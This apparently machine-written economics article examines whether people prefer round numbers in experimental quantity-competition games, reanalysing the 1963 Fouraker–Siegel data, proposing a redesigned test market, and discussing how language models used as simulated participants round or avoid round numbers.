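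The bias in this experiment was toward a familiar price and prices with large nominal payoffs, so the experiment is not direct evidence about round numbers. The size of the difference between the games is also uncertain. *The Effects of Focal Points and the Strategic Environment* (2018) argues that numbers that stood out in the students' payoff tables contributed to it. When new experiments changed which numbers stood out, the difference in initial adjustment fell by 59%. A real difference between the games remains, but the effect of salient numbers can be mistaken for an effect of strategic incentives.

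Fehr and Tyran also found that, after the change, 49% of students had rational expectations under substitutes, compared with 26% under complements. In an earlier article, *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes* (2005), they suggest that people make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more. If both producers in the quantity game make 20 out of habit, the best reply is 23, so each is 3 units off and loses 0.04·3² = 0.36 cents. In a game of complements with the same Nash quantity and penalties, where the best reply rises by half a unit for each unit the other player adds, the best reply to 20 is 21, so each player is 1 unit off and loses 0.04 cents. The shared habit costs nine times as much in the quantity game, so people have more reason to notice and correct it. A processing cost estimated in a pricing game may therefore be too high for a quantity game.

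### When people do not offset one another

The damping formula assumes that people always make the most profitable reply to their rivals. Producers who meet repeatedly may instead limit their output as long as their rivals do the same. Fehr and Tyran saw similar cooperation in pilot experiments, where students tried hard to keep prices jointly profitable. They point out that a willingness to cooperate if others do is a source of strategic complementarity. To exclude this effect, they designed their main experiment so that no other outcome could improve on the equilibrium.

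*Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes* (Potters and Suetens, 2009) kept the possibility of cooperation and compared the two types of game, with the same Nash and cooperative payoffs in each. Pairs of players cooperated significantly more under complements. Some pairs reached full cooperation sooner, but most of the difference came from pairs that never reached it. The best replies would suggest more cooperation under complements. A producer who cuts output from 22 to 20 gives its rival a reason to make 23, so the average moves back toward the Nash quantity. In a pricing game, the rival would partly match a price change.

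Hanaki and Masiliūnas provide a rough check on whether people offset a preference for a particular number. In three versions of their quantity game, participants could make from 8 to 24 units, labelled 0 to 16, and the Nash quantity was 16 units. For half the participants, a higher label meant more output, so "10" stood for 18 units. The labels were reversed for the other half, so "10" stood for 14 units. Reversing the labels lowered average output by 1.4 units, or about 9% of the Nash quantity, a much larger effect than changing the number of producers. They attribute the drop largely to the appeal of 10.

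This is more than the damping formula allows. In their game, the best reply falls by 1.5 units for each unit that the others' average rises, so a pull of δ should shift average output by only δ/2.5. A difference of 1.4 units would require the pulls in the two groups to be about 3.6 units apart. But the outputs labelled "10" were only 4 units apart, so if 10 were the only number attracting players, about nine in ten choices would have to be 10.

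More likely, participants did not fully offset one another's habits. They played with the same partners for 20 rounds, so some may have responded to low output by deliberately limiting their own, or just copied it. Other labels, such as 5 and 15, may also have attracted choices. In a repeated game, 2δ/(*n* + 1) estimates the effect for agents who respond selfishly and correctly, and a designer should expect a larger effect among real people.

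### What the habit costs

A producer who makes 20 instead of 22 against a rival who makes 22 loses 0.16 cents, or 0.8% of profit. The preference costs even less if the producer's choices already vary. With a spread of 3 and a uniform prior, a producer loses an average of 0.359 cents by missing its best reply. Adding a weight of 4 on multiples of 5 raises the loss to only 0.362 cents, because the preference mostly redistributes errors the producer would have made anyway.

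A loss this small is hard to discover by experience. If the rival's output varies with a standard deviation of 3 units, the profit from making 22 varies by about 2.6 cents from round to round. A producer who compared its average profits from 20 and 22 would need about 2,000 rounds at each before the difference was twice its standard error. A producer who knows the profit formula can calculate the better choice at once, but gains only 0.16 cents by doing so. This helps explain how the habit could survive among people who care about money and get regular feedback.

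The cost of the habit changes if the rival learns about it. A rival that expects 20 does best by making 23, and the producer at 20 then earns 18.40 cents, nearly a cent less than at the Nash quantity. The producer might not attribute this loss to its habit, because switching to 21 or 22 against a rival who makes 23 would earn only 0.08 cents more.

A habit of making 25 has the opposite effect. It costs the producer 0.36 cents while the rival makes 22, but a rival that expects 25 cuts its own output to 20 or 21, and the producer earns 20 or 21 cents. Against a rival that adjusts, a habit of making 25 is therefore more profitable than a habit of making 20, although 20 is rounder and closer to the Nash quantity.

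## Testing the model on human duopoly and triopoly data

A round-number preference barely changes average output, so a test of the model has to compare its whole distribution of choices with people's actual choices. Evans and Ganesh made this comparison using Fouraker and Siegel's 1963 experiments. The results clearly show that people do not simply choose the Nash quantity, but they are much weaker evidence for a round-number prior because of how the experiments worked and how the comparison was scored.

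### The 1963 experiments

Fouraker and Siegel recruited students to play in 32 pairs and 22 trios, each student in only one group. Gates and Westcott (1981) describe the design and reanalyse the results in *Extended Optima and Equilibria for Continuous Games, III. Comparison with Bargaining Experiments*. Each group played 25 rounds without communicating. The first three rounds were trials, and students kept the cash profit they made in the other 22. They never saw the profit formula, but each had a table of their profits from different combinations of their own output, from 8 to 32 units, and their rivals' output. In half the groups, the table also listed the rivals' profits.

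The students did not know how many rounds they would play. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (2003), in *Imitation of Successful Behaviour in Cournot Markets*, mention this because they told the players in their own, similar experiment how many rounds there would be. The difference matters for interpreting choices of 15, the joint-profit quantity for two producers. Cooperation is easier to sustain without a known last round, because neither producer has anything to gain from restraint in a round they know is the last, and this can undermine cooperation in earlier rounds too.

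Fouraker and Siegel rounded the profits in their tables, and Gates and Westcott warn that this could have scattered choices around the most profitable output. Rounding could also have let a preference for round numbers influence choices. Suppose the tables had been in whole cents. A student who expected the rival to make 20 would have seen a profit of 16 cents for every output from 17 to 23, and 15 cents for outputs from 14 to 16 and from 24 to 26. When several outputs look equally profitable, even a faint preference for round numbers can decide between them. A simulation that uses the exact formula gives its agents finer information than the students had, so the designer should give the agents the rounded table instead.

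When students could not see their rivals' profits, pairs tended toward the Nash quantity, and in the 24th round the total output of 14 of the 16 pairs supported it. When students could see those profits, neither pairs nor trios significantly favoured the Nash, joint-profit or zero-profit benchmark. Gates and Westcott suggest that students who saw only their own profits naturally maximised them, while those who also saw their rivals' profits may have found that strategy less obvious or been tempted to cooperate or compete harder.

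Evans and Ganesh pooled the data from the two versions, as Ho, Park and Su (2021) had done in *A Bayesian Level-k Model in n-Person Games*. This gave them more data, but their charts cannot show whether both versions contribute equally to the peaks at 15 and 25. Ho, Park and Su also found that people in the quantity game adapted to earlier rounds, so a single distribution for the whole experiment mixes beginners' choices with those of experienced players.

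### How well the simulation fitted

Evans and Ganesh compared three predictions: the Nash equilibrium, agents that learn only to maximise profit, and agents with varied processing costs and a uniform prior. They also applied all three to two other experiments, one in which shops competed for a limited supply of goods and one in which 36 students forecast a price that depended on their own forecasts. The table gives the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared gap between prediction and data.

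| Experiment | Nash or rational prediction | Agents that maximise profit | Agents with processing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two producers | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Three producers | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Limited supply | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Price forecasts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

In every experiment, the agents with processing costs had the lowest error on data not used for calibration. During calibration, Evans and Ganesh tried seven average processing costs and six degrees of variation between agents. The best fit always included some processing cost and some variation.

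For the producers, however, the improvement from 0.16 to 0.04 is less impressive than it looks. The Nash prediction for a pair is that everyone makes 20, but only about 20% of choices were 20, so the prediction is 80 percentage points too high for that quantity. Averaged over 25 quantities, that one miss gives an error of 0.8/√25 = 0.16, which is the entire reported error. Almost any prediction that spreads its probability across the quantities will do much better.

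If a fifth of choices were at the Nash quantity and the Nash error rounds to 0.16, a simulation that gave all 25 quantities an equal chance would have an error between 0.033 and 0.040. Evans and Ganesh's agents scored 0.04 with two producers and 0.03 with three. These scores alone don't establish that the agents predict people's outputs better than random choice, although the charts show that the agents reproduced the main peak, which random choice would not.

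A made-up set of choices shows how little this measure reveals about the smaller peaks. Suppose that 20% of choices are at 20, 10% at each of 15 and 25, and the other 60% are spread evenly over the remaining 22 quantities. The last column of the table gives the typical probability that each prediction assigned to the choices people actually made. (It is a geometric mean, which is the exponential of the average logarithm.)

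| Prediction | Root mean squared error | Typical probability of an actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 0.164 | 0 |
| All quantities equally likely | 0.038 | 4.0% |
| 20% at 20, the rest spread evenly | 0.020 | 4.8% |
| All three peaks | 0 | 5.3% |

The small difference between 4.8% and 5.3% compounds with every choice. Over 100 independent choices, the prediction with all three peaks would make the data about 20,000 times more likely than the prediction with only one. A designer testing whether a round-number prior helps should therefore report this logarithmic score as well, and always include random choice and a smooth hump among the predictions.

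Keeping each pair or trio entirely in either the calibration half or the test half of the data avoids testing the simulation on the same people used to calibrate it. This matters because the two students in a pair respond to each other for 25 rounds, and each tends to repeat earlier choices. However, this split leaves only 16 pairs and 11 trios to test on.

### Reasons to choose 15, 20 or 25

With a uniform prior, the agents missed the peaks at 15 and 25 in the two-producer market and at 20 in the three-producer market. With a new prior that favoured multiples of 5, they reproduced all the two-producer peaks, but Evans and Ganesh did not include this prior in the scores.

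Evans and Ganesh see no particular reason for people to prefer 15, but in Gates and Westcott's benchmarks it is the quantity that maximises joint profit for two producers, and 20 is the quantity at which three producers make zero profit. Cooperation could therefore explain the peak at 15 in pairs, and fierce competition could explain the peak at 20 in trios.

In the two-producer market, people may choose 20 because it is the Nash quantity, because it is a prominent number, or because it is halfway between 8 and 32. Hanaki and Masiliūnas cite earlier research in which people favoured options in the middle of a range.

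No standard benchmark falls on 25, although 25 and 15 form an equilibrium if producers use only multiples of 5. A wish to beat the rival could also lead someone to choose 25. A producer's lead over its rival is 0.04·(*a* − *R*)·(60 − *a* − *R*) cents, which is largest at *a* = 30 whatever the rival makes, by the same reasoning as for profit. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend tested this in a two-producer market with the same benchmarks by paying only the player with the larger profit in each round. In the last two rounds, every player made 30.

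Most people presumably care about their own profit as well. If a producer values a one-cent lead as much as one cent of profit, it does best to make 25 against a rival that makes 20. It earns 15 cents instead of the 16 it would earn by making 20, but the rival earns only 12. A producer that cares half as much about its lead would make about 23, and one that cares twice as much would make about 27. Since people probably differ in competitiveness, rivalry should spread choices between 20 and 30 without producing a sharp peak at 25. The peak at 25 therefore remains the best evidence of a number preference in these data.

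Gates and Westcott have their own explanation for the spread of choices, based on what they call an extended optimum. This is a pair of outputs where, if one producer makes a small change that raises its own profit at the other's expense, the other can respond with a change that restores its own profit and leaves the first worse off than before. About 59% of the possible pairs of outputs have this property, including 15 with 15, 20 with 20 and 25 with 25. As the rounds went on, students increasingly chose such pairs. This could explain why choices ranged so widely, but not why more people chose 25 than 24 or 26.

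Evans and Ganesh report the new prior's results only for two producers, so the same weights could be tested by predicting the trios' choices. Suppose each multiple of 5 has a weight of 4 and the spread is 5 units. With two producers, these values put 20% of choices at 20 and 12% at each of 15 and 25, roughly the pattern Evans and Ganesh describe. With three producers, they put 21% at the Nash quantity of 15, 14% at 10 and 12% at 20. The share at 10 is slightly higher than at 20 because the lower limit of 8 rules out many low choices, which raises average output above 15 and so slightly lowers the best reply.

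Evans and Ganesh mention a peak at 20 in the three-producer market but none at 10. If there really is no peak at 10, an equal preference for multiples of 5 cannot be the whole explanation. Giving 10 and 20 extra weight for being rounder than 15 would not help, because it would raise both.

| Explanation | Peaks with two producers | Peaks with three producers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal preference for multiples of 5 | 20, with 15 and 25 equal | 15, with 10 slightly above 20 |
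| Cooperation | 15 | 10 |
| Wish to beat rivals | 30, or a spread from 20 to 30 | 20, or a spread from 15 to 20 |
| Preference for the middle of the range | 20 | 20 |
| Reported by Evans and Ganesh | 20, 15 and 25 | 15 and 20 |

No single explanation matches both markets. A number preference combined with some rivalry would match both, but other combinations would too, so a good fit to the pooled distribution is weak evidence for any one of them.

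### What the round-by-round data could reveal

Fouraker and Siegel recorded every choice, so a researcher could check how often both members of a pair chose 15 in the same round. The 32 pairs played 704 rounds for money. If 10% of choices were 15 and the two students chose independently, both would choose 15 in about seven rounds. If every 15 were part of successful cooperation, both would choose it in about 70. If producers had instead settled into the equilibrium on multiples of 5, choices of 15 would mostly appear opposite choices of 25. Gates and Westcott give some reason to doubt this, because 15 with 25 lies outside their extended optima, and choices outside those optima were relatively scarce.

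Of the data in these experiments, the trial rounds may come closest to measuring the prior directly. No money was at stake, and under the divergence rule an agent with nothing to gain follows its prior. Three trial rounds with 130 students give 390 choices. If these choices reflect a habit, pairs and trios should favour the same numbers, even though their Nash quantities are 20 and 15 respectively. But some students may have used the trials to practise for the real rounds or to explore the table, so a difference between the groups would not rule out a habit.

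Comparing the two versions of the profit table is less conclusive. If 15 were common only when students could see their rivals' profits, cooperation would be a likely reason, but a number preference could also be stronger in that version. The longer table gave students more to think about, and Converse and Dennis found that people rely more on prominent numbers when their minds are busy.

Timing may help separate habit from cooperation, because people need time to learn to cooperate. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2012), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, had pairs and trios play 1,200 four-second rounds without knowing the profit formula. Output was highly competitive for the first 50 rounds and began to fall after about 100. Pairs eventually came close to the joint-profit quantity. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, repeated the experiment in Heidelberg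 with a different market. Three of their six pairs sustained the joint-profit quantity, and the other three settled near the Nash quantity.

These players found the joint-profit quantity from experience alone. Fouraker and Siegel's students had only 25 rounds, but they could also work out from a table that 15 each was profitable. If the share choosing 15 grew from round to round, cooperation would be the more likely cause, because a habit of choosing round numbers should be visible from the start.

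### When the Nash choice is 100

The experiment with a limited supply shows a different problem. *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Capacity Allocation Games with the Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Chen, Su and Zhao, 2012) studied two retailers who order from the same supplier. In the version that Evans and Ganesh use, the supplier has 90 units and each retailer can sell 50. Each retailer may order up to 100, and the supplier divides its stock in proportion to the orders. A retailer loses 5 for every unit it is short and 2 for every unit left over. Thirty students played 30 rounds in randomly matched pairs.

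Each retailer wants exactly 50 units. If it orders *x* and its rival orders *r*, it receives 90·*x*/(*x* + *r*), which equals 50 when *x* = 1.25·*r*. Its best reply is therefore to order a quarter more than its rival, up to the limit of 100. Since both retailers reason this way, the only Nash equilibrium is for each to order 100 and receive 45.

Agents that learned to maximise profit ordered 100, but the students most often ordered between 60 and 80. Those orders would be the best replies to a rival who orders between 48 and 64, so many students may have expected their rivals to order roughly what they could sell. Chen and colleagues explain the low orders with a quantal response equilibrium. Evans and Ganesh's agents, with a uniform prior, also fitted the orders well.

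People ordered 100 much less often than a model based on profit predicts, even though 100 was a prominent number, the largest order allowed and the Nash choice. The model already predicted 100 too often, so giving that number extra weight for its prominence would not have improved the prediction. If a simulation is wrong about what people expect of each other, a round-number prior cannot correct it.

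The students may still have favoured 60, 70 and 80 over neighbouring orders. None of these is a benchmark, whereas 50 is the number a retailer can sell and 90 is the supplier's stock. Nor are they best replies to a rival who orders a multiple of ten. (75 is a worse guide, because it is the best reply to 60.)

Evans and Ganesh's score is unlikely to reveal such peaks. Two distributions over 100 separate orders would have a root mean squared error of only √(2/100), or 0.14, even if they had nothing in common. If they calculated the error of 0.33 in the same way as for the producers, they must have grouped the orders into at most 18 ranges. Each range would then cover more than five orders on average, so most would mix round numbers with ordinary ones. A researcher looking for a number preference would need the individual orders.

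### Existing experiments with better-placed benchmarks

Hanaki and Masiliūnas recognised the same problem in a standard market with four producers, where the quantity that maximises joint profit is 10 and the competitive quantity is 20. People often choose each of these quantities, and it is unclear whether this is because the numbers stand out or because people are cooperating or competing. Hanaki and Masiliūnas therefore relabelled the outputs in their experiment so that "10" never stood for a benchmark. Participants chose "10" often in both the original and the reversed version.

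Hanaki and Masiliūnas also found that people chose the highest label, 16, more often than the lowest, 0, regardless of which meant more output, so roundness was not the only property of the labels that mattered. The labels' effect on average output weakened with practice. From round 15 onward, average output differed significantly between the two versions only in groups of three. A test that used only late rounds could therefore miss a preference that affects beginners, and one that used only early rounds could exaggerate how much that preference matters in the long run.

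Bosch-Domènech and Vriend's three-producer market is another promising source of data. As in 1963, players chose whole numbers from 8 to 32. But the joint-profit, Nash and zero-profit quantities were 15, 22 and 30, so neither 20 nor 25 was a benchmark. With a weight of 4 on multiples of 5 and a spread of 5 units, about 18% of choices should be at 20 and the same share at 25. With a uniform prior, about 7% should be at each, and the most common choice should be 22, at about 8%.

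The experiment also varied how difficult the decision was. Some players had a convenient profit table and unlimited time, while others had one minute and a confusing list of prices and costs, or no price list. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend tested whether confused players would copy whoever had earned most. They found no increase in copying, but players in the harder versions made fewer best replies.

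This comparison could help distinguish an action prior from a payoff bonus for round numbers. If confusion doubled the processing cost, multiples of 5 would still make up about half of all choices under the prior above, although more of them would be far from the best reply. Under a bonus that produced the same choices in the easy version, their share would fall to about a third. Because time and information changed together, the comparison could not separate their effects.

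Oechssler and colleagues' four-producer market only partly solves the problem of round benchmarks. Its joint-profit, Nash and zero-profit quantities are 12.375, 19.8 and 24.75, and only the first is far enough from a multiple of 5 to be useful. A producer that made 20 instead of 19.8 would lose only 0.04 points out of 392, so a choice of 20 could easily be a rounded Nash quantity.

Players in that experiment also chose by clicking on a graph instead of typing a number, and could select almost any quantity from 0 to 100. Their choices are therefore poor evidence of which numbers people prefer to type, but comparing them with typed choices would be useful. If people favour 20 when they type but not when they click, the preference probably depends on having to produce a number.

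Friedman and colleagues separated their benchmarks more widely, but the joint-profit and zero-profit quantities were the smallest and largest outputs allowed, so someone who simply liked extreme options would appear to be cooperating or competing. A good test needs benchmarks away from both round numbers and the ends of the range.

### A market designed for the test

Such a market needs only small changes to the 1963 design. Two producers would choose any whole number from 8 to 37, and the price would be 2.7 − 0.04 × total output, so *K* would be 67.5. The Nash quantity would then be 22.5, which is midway between 20 and 25 and is also the midpoint of the allowed range. The joint-profit quantity would be about 16.9 and the zero-profit quantity about 33.8.

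A producer who expects a rival to choose a round quantity still has no round best reply. The best whole-number replies to 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 are 29, 26, 24, 21, 19 and 16. Producers who choose 25 therefore cannot be doing so only because they expect others to choose 10, as they could in the original market.

The range contains 30 whole numbers, six of which are multiples of 5. A smooth, single-peaked distribution centred on 22.5 puts almost exactly a fifth of choices on those six if its spread is at least 2.5 units. The table shows the shares for a spread of 5.

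| Prior | 15 and 30 (each) | 20 and 25 (each) | 22 and 23 (each) | All multiples of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.6% | 7.1% | 8.0% | 20% |
| Weight 4 on multiples of 5 | 6.5% | 17.6% | 5.0% | 50% |

Cooperation would instead add choices around 17, and rivalry would add choices between 23 and 34. If people chose more precisely, with a spread of 1 unit, a uniform prior would put only about 3.5% of choices on multiples of 5. The experimenters should therefore estimate the spread too, rather than always using 20% as the baseline.

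As a further check, a second version could start each producer with one unit already made and ask how many to add, so that entering 20 gives an output of 21. If people like the numbers themselves, the peaks in output should move from 20 and 25 to 21 and 26. If something about the profits attracts them to 20 and 25 units, the peaks should stay there, with people entering 19 and 24. This version is less clean in one respect, because 25 is now the best entry against a rival who enters 15, and 20 is the best against a rival who enters 25. It is therefore better used to confirm the original version than to replace it.

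Before collecting data, the researchers should write down which numbers the prior favours and how strongly, using weights from a separate task such as estimating the number of dots in an image. They should also state how they will estimate the spread and processing cost, and which pairs they will use. They can then calibrate the simulation on those pairs and predict the choices of the other pairs without changing the weights. Predicting behaviour in a three-producer market would be a harder test, because the best replies would change while the prior stayed the same.

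The competing models should include a smooth hump and a version with extra weight on the benchmarks instead of the round numbers. They should also include versions that favour each of the four other sets of numbers spaced five apart, such as 11, 16, 21, 26, 31 and 36. If favouring one of those sets improved the logarithmic score as much as favouring the multiples of 5, the improvement would have little to do with roundness.

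Choices after the first round depend on the rival's earlier choices, so the simplest analysis uses one first-round choice from each person. If the true weight were 4, about 16 people would give an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% level. If it were 1.7, multiples of 5 would make up 30% of choices instead of 20%, and the same chance of detection would require about 140 people. The later rounds would show whether the preference persists as people gain experience, with each pair counted as one observation.

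## Using language models as the simulated people

In the simulations described so far, the designer writes the rule that agents use to choose. Some researchers now replace that rule with a language model, a program trained to predict text. They give it the instructions that people in an experiment would read, and record its answer as one person's choice. Training already makes the model favour some numbers over others. If it favours round numbers more than people do, adding a round-number prior makes the simulation worse. If it avoids round numbers, the simulation will lack the peaks at round numbers that real people produce.

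### Percentages and grades

*One Size Fits None*, the study of investment advice that introduced the index *b*, gave four OpenAI models the profiles of 1,000 invented clients. The models had to divide each client's money among products from a list of 20, in percentages adding up to 100. Nothing in the instructions called for round figures, but 89% to 100% of the percentages were multiples of 5, depending on the model. When the instructions required a web search for current interest rates and market conditions, the share fell to 63–69% for the three GPT-5.4 models, but only to 96% for the older GPT-4o. Giving the agents a tool can therefore change how much their choices cluster on round numbers.

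On a scale from 1 to 100, a share of 89% corresponds to a prominence weight *w* of about 32, and shares of 63% to 69% correspond to weights of about 7 to 9. The Irish respondents who rated the chance of various kinds of weather had a weight of about 4.7. This suggests that the models round more than people do, but the comparison is loose because the tasks differ and the study included no human advisers, who might also think in steps of 5%. The percentages for one client are also not independent, since if all but one are multiples of 5, the last must be too.

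An earlier study, *CBEval* (Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues, 2024), found a similar pattern when a language model graded 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100. The grades clustered at multiples of 5, and the most common was 65. Since 65 is not a prominent number, and 60 and 70 are both rounder, the peak may be due more to customs about what a middling essay deserves than to roundness. Shaikh and colleagues did not compare the grades with those of human markers.

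They also found that round numbers in a question can affect the answer. They asked GPT-4o-mini to choose between two stocks, and varied how often one of them made a loss. The probability of choosing that stock should have fallen steadily as losses became more frequent, but it peaked whenever the loss frequency was a multiple of 10. In a simulated market, agents like this might react to other people's round prices as well as set their own.

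### Random numbers

Language models tend to avoid round numbers when asked for a random number. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* compares 15 pairs of models, each pairing a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with a version trained further to follow requests (an instruction-tuned model). All were open models with at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They were asked for a random whole number in ranges such as 1 to 20, 1 to 30 and 1 to 100. In the table, 1.00 means that a group of numbers was chosen exactly as often as it would be if every number were equally likely. The figures are medians across models, including a few outside the 15 pairs, and exclude the two ends of each range.

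| Range | Multiples of 10, base | Multiples of 10, tuned | Other multiples of 5, base | Other multiples of 5, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 1.31 | 0.54 |
| 1 to 30 | 1.12 | 0.06 | 1.33 | 0.59 |
| 1 to 100 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 1.10 | 0.16 |

The base models produced multiples of 10 about as often as expected by chance, and other multiples of 5 slightly more often. The tuned models produced both groups less often than chance, especially multiples of 10. This may come from human habits in the tuning data, but that data is not public.

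Tuning also concentrated the answers on very few numbers. For the range 1 to 30, the probability that Google's gemma-3-4b would answer 17 rose from 3% to more than 99.9%. In contrast, tuning shifted Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B away from 17, the base model's most likely answer, to 15, which the tuned version gave about 99% of the time. A designer who chose that model would get an agent that nearly always picks a multiple of 5, although the typical tuned model avoids multiples of 5.

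The models broadly resemble people, who favour round numbers when expressing an amount and avoid them when trying to be random. But the evidence for these two tendencies comes from different models, commercial ones for investment advice and small open ones for random numbers. Direct comparisons with people are also scarce. For the range 1 to 10, the most likely answer was 7 in 28 of 33 tests of tuned models, and 7 is people's favourite too. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* has no matching human data for wider ranges.

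Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, made 75,600 requests for random numbers to six models in seven languages, and found that the answers depended on both the model and the language. In about a tenth of cases, DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, proposed a central number, usually 50 or 67 for the range 1 to 100, and then rejected it. This resembles a person rejecting 10 because it came to mind too easily. But the number at the end of the reasoning often differed from the final answer, so the written reasoning doesn't reliably show how the model chose.

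A preference measured with one wording may also be quite wrong for another. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026) used requests such as "Give me a number between 1 and 30", without the word "random", and let each model write its own introductory words before the number. Qwen3-8B chose 15 with a probability of 53% and 17 with 47%. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, the same model answered 17 at least 95% of the time.

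### Effects without the spread

A simulation needs to match the mix of choices people make as well as the average. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, tested 11 language models, all from 2024 or earlier, on nine experiments in operations management, covering decisions such as how much stock to order and what to bid in an auction. The larger models reproduced most of the effects found in people. For example, people order too little of a high-profit product and too much of a low-profit one, and so did nearly all the models.

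The models' distributions of choices matched people's much less well. For LLaMA-70B, one of the better models, a difference in spread accounted for more than 70% of the mismatch in four of the experiments. People's orders for the high-profit product covered a wide range, while even the strong models' orders clustered on a few values. Asking LLaMA-70B to explain its reasoning first often brought its average choice closer to people's, but did little to widen the spread.

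*Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) describes the same problem in auctions where the seller sets a reserve price, the lowest price at which the item can be sold. People's reserve prices ranged from 0 to 100, while the models' never exceeded 80. The models' prices also varied less between agents and between rounds.

Choices can cluster on a few values for reasons other than a preference for round numbers. In *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025), a study of stock ordering, models' orders clustered near the centre of the range of possible demand rather than at the most profitable quantity. If the centre is a round number, as it is in the original producers' market, a tendency to choose central values and a preference for round numbers predict the same peak.

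The usual measures of fit can also miss clustering. Zhang and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which stays small when choices only have to move a short way, so a model could score well on it and still have badly wrong peaks. For the producer whose rival makes 16, with a spread of 3 units, changing from a uniform prior to a weight of 4 on multiples of 5 raises the share of choices at 20 from 11% to 27%. The distance between the two distributions is only 0.47 units, about the same as if half the producers made one unit more.

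A simulation can match the overall distribution of answers perfectly and still contain unrealistic individuals. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) compared people's complete sets of answers to two American surveys with those of simulated respondents. All six models tested left some kinds of real respondent without a close match. Under the main settings, the models did worse than a crude method that draws each answer separately from the overall distribution of people's answers. This matters for round numbers when a few people always round and the rest never do, because identical copies of one model may reproduce the total number of round choices while giving every agent the same mild tendency to round.

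### Language models in quantity games

Studies of strategic games show even larger gaps. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had base and tuned Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes play a public goods game in which each player has 20 tokens a round. Teo compared their contributions with people's using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The average distance was between 0.40 and 0.52 for every size of model. Leaving out the round-number prior in the producer example above creates a distance of only 0.10, so most of the models' misfit must have other causes. One is that people gave less as the game went on, while the models' contributions mostly stayed level or rose.

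Teo also tried a guessing game in which players choose a number from 0 to 100 and the closest to two-thirds of the average wins. People's guesses average about 37 and vary widely. The largest model answered 44.44, which is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, at every randomness setting. In this game, the agent had too little tendency to round. Mixing models and settings raised a measure of relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people.

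*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviewed 15 studies that compared language models with people in strategic settings. The models were mostly fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people, but the studies' abstracts rarely gave the size of the difference in a comparable form.

Language models have also played the quantity game. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents choose output and investment over 300 rounds. Output fell to as little as half the Nash quantity, and average prices ranged from 10% to more than 80% above the Nash price. However, GPT-4 settled at the Nash quantity against a program that always made its best reply. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that the behaviour of Google's Gemini Pro depended heavily on its instructions. Agents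 told to maximise only the current round's profit converged on the Nash equilibrium, while those told how cooperation could pay over many rounds tended to cooperate.

Neither of these studies compares the models with people, and none of the strategic-game research described here measures clustering at round quantities. Deshpande and Jacobson report output as a fraction of the Nash quantity, so readers can't see which numbers the agents chose. Yao and colleagues describe one exchange in a related game where two agents lowered their bids from 0.5 to 0.1 and 0.2. All three are prominent numbers, but one exchange is not evidence of a general preference.

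The tendency to cooperate would also make clustering hard to detect in the original producers' market. Two agents that cut output to three-quarters of the Nash quantity would each produce 15, which is both the joint-profit quantity and a multiple of 5. The redesigned market with *K* = 67.5 is a better test for both language models and people because its joint-profit quantity is about 17.

### Measuring the model's preference

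Published figures carry over poorly, so a designer should measure the preference in the model that will run the simulation, using the same instructions, units, range, tools and answer format. For the producers, that means asking the model for a whole number of units from 8 to 32 and giving it the same profit table that the students had.

The instructions given to the model should not mention that people like round numbers. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave models scientific papers on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The models then showed loss aversion themselves, even though the papers described it as a bias, and showed more of it when the paper reported a stronger effect. A model told that people prefer round numbers would probably produce clustering too, but the strength of the clustering would reflect the description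 and would not be independent evidence about people.

If the model is open, the designer can calculate the probability of each answer directly, as in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*. A language model generates text in tokens, short pieces of text, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. To find the probability of the answer 20, the designer multiplies the probabilities of each token in "20", given the text before it, by the probability that the answer ends there. Without this last step, the probability of answering 2 could include the probability of answering 20. The designer repeats the calculation for each number from 8 to 32, adds the probabilities of alternative spellings, such as "20" with and without a space in front, and divides each number's probability by the total for all valid answers.

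That total is worth reporting because the calculated distribution may describe only a small part of what the model does. In one test, only about 15% of a small Qwen model's replies were a valid number and nothing else.

Closed models often do not provide the probabilities of possible answers, and when a model reasons before answering, those probabilities depend on the reasoning it has just written. In both cases the designer has to collect complete answers. With 400 independent answers, the margin of error on a share near 50% is about five percentage points either way. Dividing the answers among several wordings of the question is better than using one, because a change of wording can shift the results by far more than five points.

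The designer can then compare the model's answers with those of people who did the same task, separately for multiples of 10, other multiples of 5 and the remaining numbers. People also differ from one another, so the comparison needs a baseline. Zhang and colleagues used the average distance between groups of people who had done the same experiment at different sites. A model that is no further than this from people has passed a demanding test, though the designer should still check the peaks at round numbers.

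### Reweighting the answers or adding a prior

A gap in the market itself could come from cooperation or mistakes about profit as well as from number preference. To isolate the preference, the designer can give both people and the model a neutral task with the same range, such as estimating dots. Let *h*(*a*) be the share of people who answer *a* in that task, and *m*(*a*) the share of the model's answers. The corrected choice probability in the market is then

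corrected probability of *a* ∝ model's probability of *a* in the market × *h*(*a*)/*m*(*a*).

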